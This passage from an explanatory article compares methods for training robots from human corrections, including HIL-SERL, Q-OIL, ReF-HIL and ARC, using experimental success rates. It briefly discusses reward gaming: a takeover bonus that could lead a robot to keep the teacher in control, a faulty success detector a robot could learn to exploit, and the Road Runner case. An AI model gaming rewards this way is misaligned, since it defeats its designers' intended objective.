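| Clipping a USB cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

Across the 12 tasks, copying succeeded in 49.7 per cent of trials on average, while HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of every task. HIL-SERL also took 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 9.6 for copying. This is good evidence that a robot can outdo policies that copy its teacher, at least when someone can detect success and the robot can safely practise for an hour or two.

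The corrections mattered a great deal even though the training did not assume they were optimal. A version with 200 demonstrations and no corrections inserted the memory card in 48 per cent of trials and never completed the dashboard task. A robot that never finishes a task never receives a reward to learn from. Even a clumsy correction solves this problem if it gets the robot close to success.

The teacher can help too much, however. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly making long interventions that end in success, because these make the program overestimate how good the earlier states are, especially early in training. They got better results by making specific corrections and then letting the robot explore by itself.

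### A bonus for following the teacher

HIL-SERL leaves the robot to discover that the teacher's actions are worth trying. Q-OIL, the method by Teegavarapu and colleagues, encourages it to try them with a small bonus for every step the teacher controls. Its two value estimates move towards these targets:

task estimate: reward + γ × task estimate of the next step

optimistic estimate: reward + bonus + γ × task estimate of the next step

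Both use the task estimate for everything after the current step, which keeps the bonus out of the states before a takeover.

This separation matters even though the bonus was only 0.025 in most of the experiments, compared with 1 for success, because a takeover lasts many steps. With a single estimate and a discount of 0.99, 20 steps under the teacher's control would add about 0.46 to the value of getting into trouble. A robot that could keep the teacher in control indefinitely would collect a discounted total of 0.025 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.5, more than it could earn by finishing the task.

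Teegavarapu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a 20-by-20 grid, which a program had to cross with help from a noisy expert. When the program used a single estimate, the bonus spread to all the squares it had visited, and the program got stuck before reaching the goal. When it used two estimates, the values rose steadily towards the goal. In simulated manipulation tasks, the program with two estimates had about the same success rate for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the program with one succeeded less often as the bonus grew.

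The bonus fades from the data as takeovers become rarer, and the average bonus for an individual action fades as the robot adopts that action. Suppose the teacher guides the gripper towards a can from the left, and the robot starts to do the same. The robot's own approaches from the left carry no bonus, so once they make up nine out of ten examples of that action, the average bonus has dropped from 0.025 to 0.0025. Before that drop, the bonus can make up for about three steps of delay when success is 20 steps away. The robot will therefore try a slightly clumsy suggestion, but has little reason to keep following a very clumsy one.

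Q-OIL's term for copying the corrections has a fixed weight. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group at Tsinghua University, reports that a lasting pull towards human actions can hold a robot back. The group trained an arm to route two cables into slots under two conditions. One always penalised the arm for departing from a policy learned from human data, and the other dropped the penalty whenever the arm stayed reasonably close to human actions. After about 70 minutes, the arm succeeded 45 per cent of the time with the permanent penalty and 90 per cent of the time in the other condition. Each condition had only one training run, and the penalty had as much weight as the reward, so the result may be weak evidence about Q-OIL's lighter term.

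The hardest tests of Q-OIL involved two-armed robots. Teegavarapu and colleagues froze a pretrained vision-language-action model and trained a second policy to adjust the movements it produced. They compared Q-OIL with an otherwise identical program that lacked the bonus.

| Task | Test attempts per method | Success without the bonus | Success with Q-OIL | Steps under human control, without and with the bonus |
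|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle into a backpack's side pocket | 30 | 0% | 50% | 25.2% and 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker | 10 | 30% | 70% | 23.8% and 10.7% |

The bottle result, 15 successes against none, is very unlikely to be due to luck in the test attempts. The beans result, seven against three, is less conclusive, because a gap at least that large would occur about 18 per cent of the time if the two policies were equally good. The paper appears to describe a single training run per method on each task, so luck in training could have affected either result.

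### Conflicting results for HIL-SERL

Teegavarapu and colleagues also ran competing methods, with four people supervising two simulated tasks. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the step limits of 8,000 for one task and 12,000 for the other, and HG-DAgger did better than either. HIL-SERL failed again on a real arm with a small training budget, so on one task they trained the competing methods for longer to get some successes to compare.

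This contrasts sharply with the perfect scores that Luo and colleagues report for HIL-SERL. The most likely reason is the length of training. Teegavarapu and colleagues usually stopped real-robot training at 10,000 steps, which is about 17 minutes of movement at ten commands a second. Luo and colleagues trained for one to six hours, but that includes resets and other pauses.

The Tsinghua experiments support this explanation. Luo and colleagues compared their own method, ReF-HIL, with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five tasks, using the same 20 demonstrations and the same update schedule. ReF-HIL took 18 to 63 minutes of active training to reach 90 per cent success. Each figure comes from 60 test attempts.

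| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Assembling gears | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95% |
| Inserting a plug | 5% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing two cables | 5% | 0% | 95% |

In the HIL-SERL paper, teaching a robot to pick up a USB connector and plug it in took two and a half hours, so it's not surprising that the method fails at a similar task when training is much shorter.

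Varied starting positions may matter too. The eight participants whose corrections Teegavarapu and colleagues analysed trained their robots fairly successfully with HIL-SERL, averaging about 8,300 steps per run. Those robots always started from the same position, whereas the arm's starting position varied in the later comparison. Varying the start gives the robot more situations to learn about, so the same number of steps provides less practice in each.

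Neither group trained HIL-SERL for as long as its designers did, so their results don't contradict the original ones, but they suggest that the method needs that time. All these groups also ran their rivals' methods themselves, as HIL-SERL's designers did with HG-DAgger. Researchers usually know better how to tune their own method than a rival's, so an independent comparison with long training would be more informative than any of these.

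### Corrections as a guide to where to adjust

A robot that already does most of a task well may need practice only at the difficult moments. Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, use corrections to find these moments. Their method, Adaptive Residual Correction (ARC), freezes a policy learned by imitation and adds a small adjustment:

executed action = frozen policy's action + g × adjustment

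where g is either 0 or 1. For each task, a person corrects the robot during eight to ten attempts. The program uses these corrections to learn when g should be 1 and which kinds of adjustment to try. The robot then practises without the person and learns the adjustments themselves from whether it succeeds.

To decide when to adjust, the program learns to recognise the five states before each correction. The states during a correction would be misleading, because the person has already changed the situation. When the researchers trained a version on those later states, g stayed at 0 throughout ten unsupervised test runs. The version trained on the earlier states switched the adjustment on in all ten, but it anticipated only 17 of 36 corrections in held-out recordings of a marker-insertion task.

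To decide what kind of adjustment to try, the program looks for joints that move together. If people always bend the shoulder and elbow in the same proportion to lift a cup, one number can describe that movement. Two or three such combinations accounted for at least 96 per cent of the squared size of the corrections on every task, so the robot needs to search only two or three dimensions instead of seven, one for each joint.

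Singh and colleagues compared ARC with the frozen policy and with a program that predicted the person's correction directly and applied it. They tested each one in 12 trials per task.

| Task | Frozen policy | Predicting the correction | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Inserting a marker into a groove | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

On the trays, predicting the correction made the robot perform worse than leaving it alone. On the marker task, prediction and ARC differed by only two trials, which could easily be chance.

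Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also changes two things at once. ARC learned from reward and searched only a few combinations of joints, while the predictor could move all seven joints freely. They therefore trained another predictor with the same combinations and limits as ARC, but its adjustments were still quite different from ARC's. In a typical state, its largest joint movement was 0.52 degrees, compared with 0.14 for ARC. When trivial adjustments were excluded, the two moved in the same direction along the main combination only 38 per cent of the time.

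This suggests that the robot used reward to learn something other than what the person had done. But the paper gives no success rates for the matched predictor, so we don't know how much of ARC's advantage came from reward. The matched predictor also predicted corrections poorly. Training reduced its error only from 1.98 to 1.90 degrees, although the allowed combinations could have reduced it to 1.23. A robot that reproduced the corrections accurately might have done better.

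### Corrections as comparisons

It is also possible to use a correction without a task reward and without copying it. To compare a corrected movement with the one the robot had planned, the program by Wang and Fitzgerald matches 30 points on one with 30 on the other and learns a value function V from

P(corrected point is better) = Φ((V of corrected point − V of planned point) / σ)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution and σ allows for mistaken preferences. If a person pushes the arm past the red hole, the program learns that overshooting is better than continuing to the green one. It remains free to give an even higher value to stopping at the red hole, which a program that copied the push would not learn.

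Comparing the movements point by point was much better for inferring the person's goal than comparing them as wholes, with average mismatch scores of 0.07 and 0.70 respectively, where zero is perfect. For the robot's behaviour before the takeover, comparing neighbouring moments generally worked better than comparing every pair. A takeover may therefore be better evidence that things recently got worse than of how good each earlier moment was.

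Even the modest assumption that a correction improves on the robot's plan can be wrong. In the recordings by Teegavarapu and colleagues, many of the person's individual actions were worse than the robot's. A correction may still be an improvement overall when many of its steps are not, but the comparisons are probably very noisy.

Wang and Fitzgerald tested whether the learned values help to infer goals and predict corrections, but not whether a robot can learn a good policy from those values. For goal inference, they gave the program the true goals during training. Their method avoids treating corrections as optimal, but they have not yet shown that it can replace a reward.

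### What it costs to rely less on the teacher

Designers liked the assumption that supervised behaviour is optimal partly because it saved them from writing a reward. Most methods that drop the assumption need a reward again.

| Method | What the teacher has to get right | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| RLIF | when to step in | no task reward |
| HIL-SERL | reaching states from which the robot can succeed | a reward for success |
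| Q-OIL | suggesting actions worth trying | a reward for success |
| ARC | when to step in and roughly which way to adjust | a reward for success and a fairly good starting policy |
| Temporal preferences | improving on the robot's plan | no task reward, but known goals for training |

For assembly tasks, this can take little effort, since five minutes of examples may be enough to train a success detector. But the detector has to be very reliable. Luo and colleagues report an accuracy above 95 per cent and add examples to deal with the remaining mistakes. If a detector checks every step of a 100-step attempt and wrongly detects success 1 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it will give at least one false reward in 63 per cent of attempts. Errors that always occur in the same position are worse, because the robot can learn to go there, much as the Road Runner program found the corner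 that its Blocker did not cover.

In a school, it is hard to say what the detector should count as success. If success means what a child has learned by the end, the tutoring robot in Plymouth would have had 25 rewards to learn from, for 655 actions. It would also have had to try out actions on children to see what worked, which Senft and colleagues wanted to avoid.

RLIF doesn't need such a detector, but it would have worked poorly with the Plymouth teacher, who blocked many suggestions that she considered good. If every suggestion risks a penalty and waiting never does, the best policy is to suggest nothing. Copying the actions she chose would at least have taught the robot to do something. Copying is therefore better when nobody can measure success and the teacher's interruptions don't reliably indicate mistakes.

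Copying the teacher can also be better when the teacher is very good. In simulations with a teacher who always succeeded, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that HG-DAgger was competitive with the methods that use reward. On the walking task in the RLIF experiments, copying an excellent teacher who controlled the robot about 85 per cent of the time scored 113, slightly more than RLIF's 109.

Copying can learn from an action without waiting to see where it leads, which gives it an advantage over HIL-SERL when training time is short. That may explain why HG-DAgger did so much better at pushing the T-shaped block. ReF-HIL did better still in the same experiment, so learning from reward can sometimes work even when time is short. Some tasks leave little room to improve the success rate. Copying already clipped the USB cable in 95 of 100 trials, although it took 7.2 seconds on average, compared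 with 4.2 for HIL-SERL.
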